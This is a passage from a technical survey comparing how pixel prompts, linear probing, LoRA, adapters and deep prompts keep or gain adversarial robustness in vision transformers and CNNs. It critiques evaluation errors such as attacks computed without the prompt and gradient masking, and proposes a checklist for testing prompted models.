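Adversarial fine-tuning, which changes the backbone's weights, has similar difficulties. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of standard backbones often transfers poorly even at small perturbation budgets, and sometimes ends with near-random accuracy. The model starts to learn the new task much later in training than it would on clean images. The paper proposes changing ε on a schedule during training. Zhou and colleagues trained every prompt for 60 epochs at a fixed ε, and some of their standard backbones also ended near chance, with 1.00% clean accuracy on the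 101 food classes when they used padding. A schedule might help adversarial prompting too, though a prompt has much less freedom to adapt than a full set of weights.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) likewise finds that high robustness on a new task still requires adversarial training on that task. Replacing PGD with the one-step FGSM during fine-tuning cut training time by a factor of four and lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.39 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. One-step training often breaks down when a network learns from scratch, but it was stable during fine-tuning, especially when few parameters were trainable. With linear probing, it remained stable up to 32/255. A prompt with a linear mapping also has few trainable parameters, so FGSM might avoid much of the computation that has discouraged people from using adversarial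 prompting.

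## Whether adapters, deep prompts and linear heads keep robustness equally well

A pixel prompt changes the backbone's input, and a linear head changes how its output features are used. Adapters, LoRA and deep token prompts directly change the features in many or all of the backbone's layers. They can adapt more to the new task, but they can also undo more of the robustness gained from adversarial pretraining.

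### Early results with a new linear head

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested which layers of a network make it robust. They divided an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained those on clean CIFAR images. Robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when they reset only the final blocks, but dropped suddenly when they reset more. Most of the robustness was therefore in the features that the earlier layers compute.

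Less robustness carried over when the task changed. A robust ResNet-50 had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 5/255. With a new linear head trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, it had 88.3% clean and 22.7% robust accuracy, although CIFAR-10 is the easier task. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from the start had 53.1% robust accuracy. With very few training images per class, however, keeping the backbone frozen gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarially fine-tuning the whole network.

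Training a new head can also reduce robustness when the task stays the same. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer of a robust network on clean images can raise clean accuracy noticeably but lower robust accuracy by more. Ordinary prompts on robust backbones also lost robustness in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

### Six methods on the same backbones

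Hua and colleagues made the most complete comparison. They tested full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, deep prompts (ten per layer), linear probing, and bias tuning, which trains only the constants that each layer adds. All six methods train a new linear classifier. The backbones were ViT-B and Swin-B, each in a standard version and a robust version adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. They trained on the new task with PGD-7 and tested with PGD-10, both at 8/255.

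The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for Swin after adversarial training on the new task. Caltech-256 has 257 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: standard backbone | CIFAR-10: robust backbone | Caltech-256: standard backbone | Caltech-256: robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.79 | 59.12 | 34.77 | 49.13 |
| Adapters | 32.83 | 55.70 | 10.27 | 52.73 |
| LoRA | 47.67 | 56.88 | 0.28 | 50.25 |
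| Bias tuning | 35.02 | 56.94 | 1.44 | 52.43 |
| Deep prompts | 35.12 | 57.38 | 18.36 | 53.07 |
| Linear probing | 1.62 | 37.30 | 0.60 | 54.47 |

On a robust backbone, the four methods that change the features with few parameters perform almost equally well, staying within about three points of each other on both tasks, and within four on ViT. The number of added parameters matters little, even though on ViT it ranges from about 92,000 for deep prompts to about 590,000 for LoRA and about 1.8 million for adapters.

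On a standard backbone, whether Swin or ViT, only full fine-tuning reached 20% on Caltech-256. Hua and colleagues conclude that the other methods need a robust backbone, but this is too strong for CIFAR-10, where LoRA on a standard Swin came within about four points of full fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that pixel prompts could be made fairly robust on a standard backbone only when the images were small. Caltech-256 is also harder because its training set had only 57 images per class, compared with thousands for CIFAR-10.

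Pretraining on more data did not make up for the lack of adversarial training. Hua and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP's ViT, which was pretrained on a far larger dataset than ImageNet. Its robust accuracy on Caltech-256 was at most 6.6% with any of the six methods. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than the standard ImageNet backbone with five of the six, including linear probing.

Training probably caused some of these failures. LoRA's 0.28% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 is no better than guessing, and its clean accuracy was just as low. The ε schedule from *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* prevents much of the same collapse in full fine-tuning. The model trains on clean images for the first quarter of the epochs, the attack grows to full strength over the next half, and it stays there for the last quarter. With a CLIP ViT on Caltech-256 at 8/255, the schedule raised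 clean accuracy from 23.0% to 70.7% and robust accuracy from 7.3% to 33.7%, so CLIP's features were evidently usable.

The paper leaves open whether the schedule would also work for LoRA. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) tries a related idea on CLIP, using a curriculum of changing attacks instead of attacks of fixed strength, and reports a model that is both accurate and robust. The low figures for standard backbones may therefore understate how robust LoRA and the other methods can be.

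### Inherited and trained robustness

Hua and colleagues separate two sources of robustness by training each method twice on the same robust backbone, once on clean images and once on attacked ones. They call the robust accuracy after clean training inherited, because it must come from the backbone. They credit any further robust accuracy to adversarial training on the new task. The table gives their results for Swin on Caltech-256, in per cent.

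| Method | Robust accuracy after clean training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Share from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.16 | 49.13 | 99.7 |
| Adapters | 3.90 | 52.73 | 92.6 |
| LoRA | 1.49 | 50.25 | 97.0 |
| Bias tuning | 0.79 | 52.43 | 98.5 |
| Deep prompts | 11.50 | 53.07 | 78.3 |
| Linear probing | 47.10 | 54.47 | 13.5 |

Linear probing keeps most of its robustness without any adversarial training because it can't alter the features. The other methods can alter them, and the clean training objective doesn't include keeping them robust. Changing only the constants in each layer was enough to remove almost all the robustness.

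Linear probing's advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10. After clean training, linear probing on Swin had 21.9% robust accuracy, compared with 14.6% for deep prompts. On ViT, LoRA inherited slightly more robustness than linear probing, with 21.6% against 19.9%.

The shares in the last column can make the backbone look less important than it is. A robust backbone makes later adversarial training work better, and the subtraction counts that whole benefit as part of the training's share. By this measure, full fine-tuning gets 99.7% of its robustness from adversarial training, yet it reached only 34.8% when it started from a standard Swin, 14 points less than from a robust one. The backbone matters even more for deep prompts. Adversarial training on a standard backbone gave them 18.4%, clean training on a robust one gave 11.5%, and adversarial training on a robust one gave 53.1%, far more than the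 sum of the other two.

Hua and colleagues did not test pixel prompts, but the same subtraction can be applied to Zhou and colleagues' results for a full-image prompt with a linear mapping. On the robust XCiT, adversarial prompting supplied 19% of the final robust accuracy on pets, 33% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on traffic signs. Across Hua and colleagues' two backbones and two tasks, the share was 14% to 45% for linear probing and 75% to 81% for deep prompts. Pixel prompts seem closer to linear probing, which makes sense because neither changes the layers between the input and the output. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues used a smaller attack, which favours inherited robustness.

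### Where linear probing falls behind

Linear probing preserves features well, but those features still have to suit the new task. The next table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack, again for adversarially trained systems on the robust Swin. Hua and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds (CUB-200) | Stanford Dogs |
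|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54.9 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| Adapters | 50.8 | 29.2 | 66.7 | 40.3 | 68.5 |
| LoRA | 53.0 | 29.0 | 62.8 | 44.7 | 63.3 |
| Bias tuning | 52.3 | 31.0 | 65.8 | 46.2 | 67.3 |
| Deep prompts | 52.3 | 29.7 | 66.3 | 40.3 | 67.3 |
| Linear probing | 26.6 | 18.4 | 65.7 | 40.4 | 73.5 |

Linear probing had about half the robust accuracy of deep prompts on CIFAR-10 but led by six points on Stanford Dogs. Hua and colleagues looked for a way to predict this from clean training alone. They measured how far linear probing (LP) falls short of full fine-tuning (FT), first in clean accuracy after clean training and then in robust accuracy after adversarial training:

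transferred accuracy = [ acc(LP) − acc(FT) ] / acc(FT)

transferred robustness = [ rob(LP) − rob(FT) ] / rob(FT)

On CIFAR-10, linear probing reached 90.3% clean accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 98.7%, a relative difference (transferred accuracy) of −8%. Under PGD attack, they reached 37.3% and 59.1%, a relative difference (transferred robustness) of −37%. On Caltech-256, transferred accuracy was −3%, but transferred robustness was +11%, in favor of linear probing. Across five datasets, transferred accuracy and transferred robustness had a correlation of 0.896.

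A linear head's clean accuracy and robustness probably both depend on whether the backbone's features already separate the new classes. If they do, the head can use them as they are and keep their robustness. Otherwise, it has to rely on weak combinations of features, which lower its clean accuracy and are easier to attack. Because the features are fixed, a limit on how far an attack can move them also limits the damage to the new classifier, which is why theorists have concentrated on linear probing.

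The correlation of 0.896 is less well supported than it looks. Hua and colleagues trained 51 models and paired every linear probe with every fully fine-tuned model on the same dataset, so many of the points share models. Much of the pattern probably comes from differences between only five datasets. Still, the test needs only two rounds of clean training to indicate whether adversarial linear probing is worth trying.

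Stanford Dogs is also an unusually favourable case. Its pictures come from ImageNet, so the backbone had probably seen many of the test pictures during adversarial pretraining. Linear probing reached 91.6% clean accuracy there, compared with 65.9% for full fine-tuning. A method can lose this much accuracy by changing good features, but few new tasks overlap so heavily with the pretraining task.

### Attacks larger than the pretraining budget

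The ranking on Stanford Dogs also depends on how strong the attack is. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, linear probing led with 73.5%, ahead of adapters at 68.5% and deep prompts at 67.3%. At 8/255, linear probing fell to 30.9%, behind adapters at 36.3%, bias tuning at 35.9%, deep prompts at 34.4% and LoRA at 32.4%. Only full fine-tuning did worse, at 20.1%.

Hua and colleagues attribute the change to pretraining, which made the backbone robust to perturbations of up to 4/255. Linear probing can't make the features robust to larger ones. The other methods can adjust the features during adversarial training at 8/255, so they lose less robustness. The robustness that pixel prompts inherited also fell this way when Zhou and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget.

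Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, linear probing still led on Stanford Dogs, with 45.5% compared with 43.1% for deep prompts. AutoAttack at the same budget lowered linear probing by another 14.6 points, but the other methods by only 5 to 9. PGD-10 therefore overstates the robustness of linear probing, including in the tables above that use it.

### Robust linear initialisation

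Hua and colleagues combine the strengths of the two approaches in a method they call robust linear initialisation, or RoLI:

1. Take a robust backbone, freeze it, and train a linear head on attacked images from the new task.
2. Keep that head and add the adapters or LoRA corrections, set to zero so that they have no effect at first. For full fine-tuning or bias tuning, unfreeze the relevant weights.
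3. Continue adversarial training with the chosen method.

Without the first step, the head starts with random weights, so its early gradients carry little information about the task and probably damage robust features before the head has learned to use them. RoLI doesn't work directly with deep prompts, because a prompt set to zero still has an effect. Attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens, so even a zero prompt takes some weight from the image patches.

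Across four methods and five datasets, RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2.44. (One caption in the paper swaps the two numbers.) Under AutoAttack, the average gain was 3.53 points. Full fine-tuning benefited most, rising from 48.3% to 57.0%, while bias tuning, adapters and LoRA gained 1.0 to 3.1 points.

Most of the gain for full fine-tuning came from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. Without that dataset, the average gain would be 3.1 points instead of 8.7. Linear probing alone had reached the same 73.5%, with the same clean accuracy (91.55%) and the same robust accuracy at 8/255. The second stage of training evidently changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from keeping the linear probe's result.

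On Caltech-256, adapters, LoRA and bias tuning were all within 0.2 points of linear probing under PGD. Full fine-tuning improved on linear probing there, from 65.7% to 70.4% under AutoAttack. On the bird images, where linear probing was weak, RoLI lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 1.5 points for adapters, 2.9 for LoRA and 4.2 for bias tuning. RoLI seems most useful when the linear probe is already good and the next stage is flexible enough to improve on it.

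RoLI also takes longer, because it needs two rounds of adversarial training. Starting from a head trained on clean images is faster and gives part of the benefit. With full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, robust accuracy under PGD was 49.1% from a random head, 52.9% from a clean head and 55.4% from an adversarially trained one. The paper also reports average gains of 7 to 10 points over two earlier methods, TWINS and AutoLoRA, but the results for those methods used a ResNet-50, so part of the difference may come from RoLI's Swin backbone.

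### Results from 2024 to 2026

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison, but several have tested parts of it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 backbones, two adversarial losses and six small datasets, with training at 4/255. The three best systems all used robust backbones, both with linear probing and after five epochs of full fine-tuning. After 50 epochs, a standard ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet came first, and the best system with a robust backbone came ninth.

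These results support Hua and colleagues on frozen backbones but not on full fine-tuning, where a standard backbone can evidently match a robust one given enough training. The comparison somewhat disadvantages robust pretraining, since all five robust backbones were trained on the smaller ImageNet. The ranking also counts performance on clean images and on images with ordinary damage such as blur, alongside adversarial attacks. On the paper's combined measure, the best fully fine-tuned system scored 53% higher than the best linear probe, so freezing the backbone lowers overall performance even when it preserves robustness.

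Linear probing also preserves the backbone's weaknesses. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard ViT to five datasets with seven methods, using only clean images, and attacked it with a perturbation budget of just 1/255. They scored each method on the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy it reached during training, and linear probing came last on three datasets. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy with LoRA, adapters, bias tuning and full fine-tuning peaked at about 25% after about 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy kept rising to about 90%. Stopping early might therefore save some robustness, though not much given how small the perturbations were. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also found that a backbone's vulnerability on ImageNet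 strongly predicts its vulnerability after linear probing.

The best result for small modules on a standard backbone comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*. They compared a standard and an adversarially trained ViT and found that the largest differences were in layer normalisation, which rescales the features before each main step. Ordinary LoRA leaves this part alone. They therefore normalise the input to each LoRA correction again, with a newly learned scale and offset:

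h = W·x + B·A·LN(x)

Here W is the frozen matrix, B and A are LoRA's two thin matrices, and LN is the new normalisation. The method adds these modules throughout the network, including the layer that first turns image patches into vectors. It trains about 5% as many parameters as full adversarial fine-tuning, and on CIFAR-10 it came within one to two points of full fine-tuning's accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack. But CIFAR-10 is the dataset where ordinary LoRA had already done well on a standard backbone, so this result doesn't show how well the method would do on harder tasks.

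Other recent work adapts CLIP from a few images per class. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains LoRA adversarially on 16 images per class and reports clean accuracy similar to that of undefended methods. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) trains deep visual prompts together with text prompts and tests them with PGD-100 at 1/255 and 4/255. Both budgets are well below the 8/255 at which Hua and colleagues found that CLIP did so badly, so good results at these budgets wouldn't contradict theirs.

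Adapters can also strengthen a backbone that is already robust. *DIGN* (2026) freezes a robust classifier and adversarially trains small adapters while adding random noise to the images. With about 6% more parameters, this narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The tests included attacks on the full pipeline that averaged the gradient over many noise samples, which matters because random noise can otherwise make an attack less effective. These adapters improved the classifier on its original task, and nobody seems to have tried them on a new one.

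## Whether the attack was computed through the prompt

A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only if the attack was computed on the system being tested, which includes the prompt. Because a frozen backbone also runs without its prompt, it is easy to compute perturbations on the backbone alone, add the prompt afterwards, and mistake the result for robustness. Even an attack on the full system can fail if the system's gradients are uninformative.

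### Gradient masking and its signs

PGD follows gradients towards a higher loss. Gradient masking removes or distorts those gradients, so PGD can fail even when adversarial examples exist within the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences whose inventors had claimed white-box robustness at a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

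The masking had three causes. Some defences contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others made random changes, so the gradient differed on every run. The rest chained so many computations together that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one, although extra steps should only help.
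- An attack without gradients does better than a white-box attack, although it has less information.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Robust accuracy barely falls as the budget grows.
- Some pictures survive even with an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that white-box attacks should beat attacks transferred from a similar model. The ResNet-152 system in *TARP-VP* failed a version of this check, since the transferred attack did more damage than the white-box one. Passing every check doesn't rule out masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and notes that testers may remain unsure because the right attack may not have been found yet.

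### Prompts trained on the wrong gradients

The clearest example of an attack on the wrong network comes from *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, which Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They adversarially trained token prompts for CIFAR-10 on a standard ViT-B, then compared two attacks. The first ignores the prompts:

γ = argmax over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + γ), y )

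The second includes them:

γ_P = argmax over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(P, x + γ), y )

P stands for the prompts and f for the transformer with its classifier. The second attack computes the gradient at every PGD step with the prompts in place. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The deep versions also retrain the layer that turns patches into tokens.

| Prompts and training loss | Clean | PGD-10 without prompts | FGSM without prompts | PGD-10 through prompts |
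|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, adversarial training | 93.21 | 87.62 | 78.92 | 1.15 |
| Shallow, TRADES | 89.79 | 84.87 | 79.65 | 1.01 |
| Deep, adversarial training | 94.84 | 90.30 | 82.49 | 3.04 |
| Deep, TRADES | 92.64 | 89.65 | 85.93 | 3.17 |

Training also used the first attack, so the prompts learned to resist perturbations computed against the unprompted transformer. These perturbations did little harm to the prompted transformer.

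The first attack is better described as a transfer attack from the bare backbone. Eskandar and colleagues instead attribute the result to gradient obfuscation, citing the fact that FGSM did more damage than PGD although it takes only one step. But the prompted model's gradients were evidently usable, since PGD defeated almost every picture in ten steps when it followed them. Transfer could also explain the FGSM result, because extra steps fit a perturbation more closely to the network it was computed on, which can make it less effective on another.

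### The black-box check

Eskandar and colleagues also ran two attacks that use no gradients from the prompted model. RayS queries the model with many altered images and uses only the labels it returns. AdaEA computes perturbations on several other networks and transfers them to the prompted model. The table compares both attacks with PGD through the prompts, on the deep versions. The ADAPT rows are for prompts that Eskandar and colleagues trained against the second attack.

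| System | PGD-10 through prompts | RayS | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3.04 | 5.06 | 66.55 |
| TRADES | 3.17 | 11.71 | 66.27 |
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 38.27 | 43.05 | 58.21 |
| ADAPT, KL | 40.21 | 40.09 | 52.06 |

RayS, which does not use gradients, confirms that the first two systems have almost no robustness. Under the transferred attack, the four systems rank in nearly the opposite order, with the two broken ones first. This is direct evidence against the view in *TARP-VP* that transferred attacks are the more reliable way to compare prompted models. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that the broken systems did well because both their training and AdaEA relied on gradients from standard networks.

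### Why the "adaptive" attack is an ordinary one

Eskandar and colleagues call the second attack adaptive, a word researchers normally use for an attack designed around a particular defence. But this attack is simply PGD on the model under test, and adversarial training as Madry and colleagues defined it would have used the prompted model's gradients from the start. The fall from 87.62% to 1.15% therefore shows that training and testing on another network's gradients fails, not that adversarial training fails with prompts.

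For a pixel prompt, the difference between the two attacks is a single addition. By the chain rule, the gradient for the original picture is

∇ₓL = J_gᵀ · ∇_z L( W · f_S(z) + b, y ), evaluated at z = g(x) + δ ⊙ M

where J_g is the derivative of the resizing or padding step. If the mask is fixed, the prompt δ affects only the point z at which the attacker takes the gradient. A full-pipeline attack therefore costs practically nothing extra.

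Researchers have still computed attacks without the prompt more than once. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) included the prompt when computing attacks for training, but apparently not for testing. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes a visual prompting baseline for CLIP in which even the training perturbation does not depend on the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues define both their training objective and their measure of robustness on the whole system, so they were already using the full-pipeline attack. Xu and colleagues also attacked through the prompts, but without the step that selects one. One of the models they tested, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, had 44.94% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without a prompt. Frequency Prompting, an earlier defence, seemed to raise this to 51.50%. When Xu and colleagues retrained the prompt and attacked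 through it with 40 steps, accuracy was 32.22%, so the prompt had probably made the model less robust.

### The ADAPT loss and its results

ADAPT trains the prompts on

L_ADAPT = L( f(P, x), y ) + λ · L_adv

where L_adv takes one of two forms. The cross-entropy version is L( f(P, x + γ_P), y ), much like the loss that Chen, Lorenz and colleagues had used. The KL version borrows the consistency term from TRADES. What ADAPT adds is mainly the correct gradient and a choice of which parts to train.

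Eskandar and colleagues insert prompts at every layer and also train the patch embedding (the layer that turns patches into tokens) and a new linear classifier. In total, they train 820,000 parameters, about 1% of the model. The next table compares this method on CIFAR-10 with full fine-tuning and with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The PGD and AutoAttack attacks are both computed through the prompts.

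| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, prompts | 92.64 | 3.17 | 4.20 |
| MART, prompts | 52.28 | 12.10 | 15.25 |
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 |
| ADAPT, KL | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 |
| Adversarial training, all weights | 82.42 | 53.41 | 34.77 |

The robust accuracy of about 40% in ADAPT's abstract was measured under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, ADAPT's robust accuracy is at most half that, and full fine-tuning scores about 15 points higher than ADAPT. ADAPT also trained the patch embedding, so the backbone wasn't entirely frozen. With the patch embedding frozen, robust accuracy under PGD was 26.75% for the cross-entropy version and 29.25% for the KL version. ADAPT took 18 hours to train, compared with 11 for full adversarial fine-tuning.

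The AutoAttack column also has a problem. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so accuracy under it should be no higher than under PGD-10. But it is higher for TRADES, MART and NFGSM, a one-step training method (for NFGSM, 2.03% under AutoAttack against 0.1% under PGD-10). Eskandar and colleagues may have used different budgets, images or preprocessing for the two attacks, but this is unconfirmed, and they don't give a numerical value for ε.

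The anomaly affects the rankings. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, prompts trained with MART scored 19.36% under AutoAttack, ahead of both versions of ADAPT (13.81% and 10.96%) and even full fine-tuning (16.33%). The order was reversed under PGD. PGD and RayS both show that the older training methods failed, so that finding is well supported, but how robust ADAPT is remains less certain.

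### One prompted layer or many

Eskandar and colleagues also tested whether deep prompts work better only because they have more parameters. They kept the total at 96 tokens and spread them over more and more layers, training and testing each arrangement with attacks computed through the prompts.

| Prompted layers × tokens per layer | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 96 | 27.33 | 18.34 |
| 2 × 48 | 32.74 | 21.07 |
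| 4 × 24 | 40.03 | 24.83 |
| 6 × 16 | 40.78 | 25.49 |
| 8 × 12 | 41.14 | 25.68 |
| 12 × 8 | 40.24 | 25.17 |

The proposed explanation is that prompts at the first layer only give the same fragile network a different input, while prompts at later layers change the features it computes. The number of parameters does not explain the improvement, since all six systems have 81,000. But most of the improvement came from the first four layers, and it came from classifying more clean pictures correctly. The share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from 67% with prompts at one layer to 63% with prompts at twelve.

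### Near zero in one study, clear gains in another

ADAPT shows that prompts on a standard backbone can gain some robustness when training uses the right gradients. Zhou and colleagues found the same with pixel prompts. Adversarial prompting failed in *TARP-VP*, but that study differs from Zhou and colleagues' in several ways.

| | *TARP-VP* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 4/255, and 8/255 for ResNet-18 |
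| Prompt | Border 16 pixels wide | Wide padding or full image |
| Optimiser | SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation, 20 epochs | AdamW, 60 epochs |
| Reported figure | Epoch with the highest robust accuracy | Average of three runs |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, linear mapping, 4/255 | Not reported | 17.6 to 44.4% |
| Same, 8/255 | 0 to 0.8% | 15.9 to 18.4% |

The perturbation budget explains only part of the conflict. A classifier that always predicts the same class gets 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so Zhou and colleagues' gains at 8/255 are modest.

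The results in *TARP-VP* are hard to explain as a limit of prompts because they are well below the same 10%. A linear mapping can reach 10% by setting all its weights to zero, which gives a constant answer, and adversarial training should find at least that solution if nothing better exists. Some of Zhou and colleagues' failures look like this. On the 397 scene classes, several systems had 2.19% accuracy both with and without an attack, which is probably the share of the largest class. In *TARP-VP*, then, either the optimisation failed or the training attack differed from the test attack.

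Reporting the best epoch can only raise robust accuracy, so it can't explain a result near zero. But it makes the clean accuracies of 12% to 41% harder to interpret. If the highest robust accuracy was 0, every epoch tied, and the reported clean accuracy may come from an early epoch.

The training loss is a plausible explanation. When Zhou and colleagues switched to TRADES at 8/255, their standard ResNet-18 fell to 2.28% with padding and 5.37% with a full-image prompt, not far above the results in *TARP-VP*. However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe ordinary adversarial training, not TRADES. Their formula for the prediction also applies softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, after the output mapping. Common software for the cross-entropy loss already applies softmax. If their program therefore applied it twice, gradients on confident predictions would be very small, weakening both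 the training and the attack. That would fit the implausible white-box result for ResNet-152, but it is a guess.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues offer the mismatch between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as their explanation, but it applies equally to Zhou and colleagues' work. Both groups provide code, so someone could settle the matter by running both programs on the same ResNet-50 with the same budget.

### A robust accuracy that ignores the budget

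Zhou and colleagues' figures have a separate problem. The table shows ResNet-18 with an ordinary full-image prompt and a linear mapping. The prompts are the same at both budgets, so only the attack changes.

| Backbone and task | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, traffic signs | 8.48 | 6.66 |
| Robust, traffic signs | 16.32 | 6.26 |
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
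| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 35.20 | 5.37 |

On traffic signs, doubling the budget lowered the standard backbone's robust accuracy by less than two points, leaving it slightly above that of the robust backbone. The network had no robustness on ImageNet, yet it still classified roughly 840 of the 12,630 test pictures correctly under the larger attack. This is one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list.

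One possible cause is the loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of label j is

∂L/∂s_j = p_j − 1 if j is the correct label, and p_j otherwise

where p_j is the probability the system gives that label. If the correct label leads another by 10, the other's probability is about 0.00005. With a lead of 110, the probability is too small for a 32-bit number to hold, and once that is true of every wrong label the gradient is exactly zero. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm starts PGD from the clean picture, with no random offset, so a zero gradient would leave it there for all 20 steps at any budget.

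A learned linear layer can stretch the scores far enough for this to happen. The same attack on the same backbone left 0.00% with each of the three one-to-one mappings. But the linear layer can't be the only cause, because on chest X-rays a standard backbone with a full-image prompt kept 10.74% even with a one-to-one mapping, compared with the implausible 40.23% with a linear one.

The paper's appendix includes stronger attacks, but only on a robust ViT-S with adversarial prompting. On flowers, accuracy falls in the expected order, from 60.42% under Square Attack to 47.18% under FGSM, 44.08% under PGD-20 and 40.89% under AutoAttack. On scenes, accuracy is again higher under AutoAttack (30.02%) than under PGD (26.03%). Zhou and colleagues also ran up to 100 PGD steps on a robust ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. They report no such checks for standard backbones, so their most surprising result,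 that adversarial prompting alone gives a standard XCiT over 40% accuracy on two tasks, was measured only with PGD-20.

### How to evaluate a prompted model

The following procedure would catch the errors above. It assumes an attacker who has the prompt file.

1. Write the whole system as one function from the original picture to the scores for the new labels, including resizing, the prompt, any mask generator and the output mapping. Check that this function reproduces the reported clean accuracy.
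2. Put the perturbation on the pixels of the target picture, before padding or enlargement. Keep it within ε and within the valid colour range, and state ε. (Zhou and colleagues attack the right pixels, but their printed algorithm enforces only the first limit, which gives the attacker slightly too much freedom.)
3. Run PGD through the whole function from at least five random starting points, and count a picture as robust only if it survives all of them. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. The phase prompts of Xu and colleagues lost ten points between step 20 and step 40.
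4. Repeat the attack with a loss on the raw scores, such as max over j ≠ y of s_j − s_y. The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores doesn't shrink when the system is confident. It lowered the cross-entropy version of ADAPT from 38.27% to 35.94%.
5. If the prompt depends on the picture, let the attack change the prompt too. Compute gradients through a mask generator. If a predicted label selects the prompt, attack through each candidate prompt in turn and test every result on the complete system. For a random step, average the gradient over many draws. For a step without a useful derivative, run it normally going forward and substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Prompts tuned at test time need the tuning inside the attack.
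6. Run AutoAttack on the same function, pictures and budget. If it gives a higher accuracy than PGD, look for the error before reporting either number. Add a gradient-free attack with thousands of queries per picture and an attack transferred from the public backbone, then report the share of pictures that survive everything.
7. Plot robust accuracy against ε, up to a budget large enough to turn any picture grey. The curve should fall steadily to zero, or to the share of one class if the system gives a constant answer.
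8. Run the same attacks on an ordinary prompt with a standard backbone, which should end near zero, and on the output mapping without a prompt. Choose the training epoch on separate validation pictures, and give clean and robust accuracy over the whole test set.

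## Learned text prompts on frozen CLIP models

CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed list of labels. An image encoder and a text encoder turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same length, which is 512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 version. To tell cats from dogs, a user writes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. The probability of class j is

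p(j | x) = exp( cos(z(x), t_j) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(z(x), t_k) / τ )

where z(x) is the picture's vector, t_j is the text vector for class j, and τ is a small constant, usually 0.01.

If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine is the dot product t_j · z(x). The text vectors are then the rows of a weight matrix, and CLIP is a linear classifier on the image encoder's features. Changing the wording changes only these weights, so a text prompt acts as an output mapping. To learn a prompt, developers replace "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors, called the context, and keep both encoders frozen. The text vectors don't depend on the image, so an attacker who has the prompt can calculate them once and then run PGD on the image encoder as usual.

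### Adversarial prompt tuning

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, trained the context v on attacked pictures:

min over v of the average of [ max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of L( p(· | x + γ; v), y ) ]

In one version all classes share a context, and in the other each class has its own. A shared context of 16 vectors has only 8,192 parameters. Training used PGD-3 attacks computed through the current prompt at every step, and testing used PGD-100 attacks computed through the finished prompt. The image encoder was a ViT-B/32 already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table shows average percentage accuracy over 11 datasets after training on all available images (100 per class for ImageNet).

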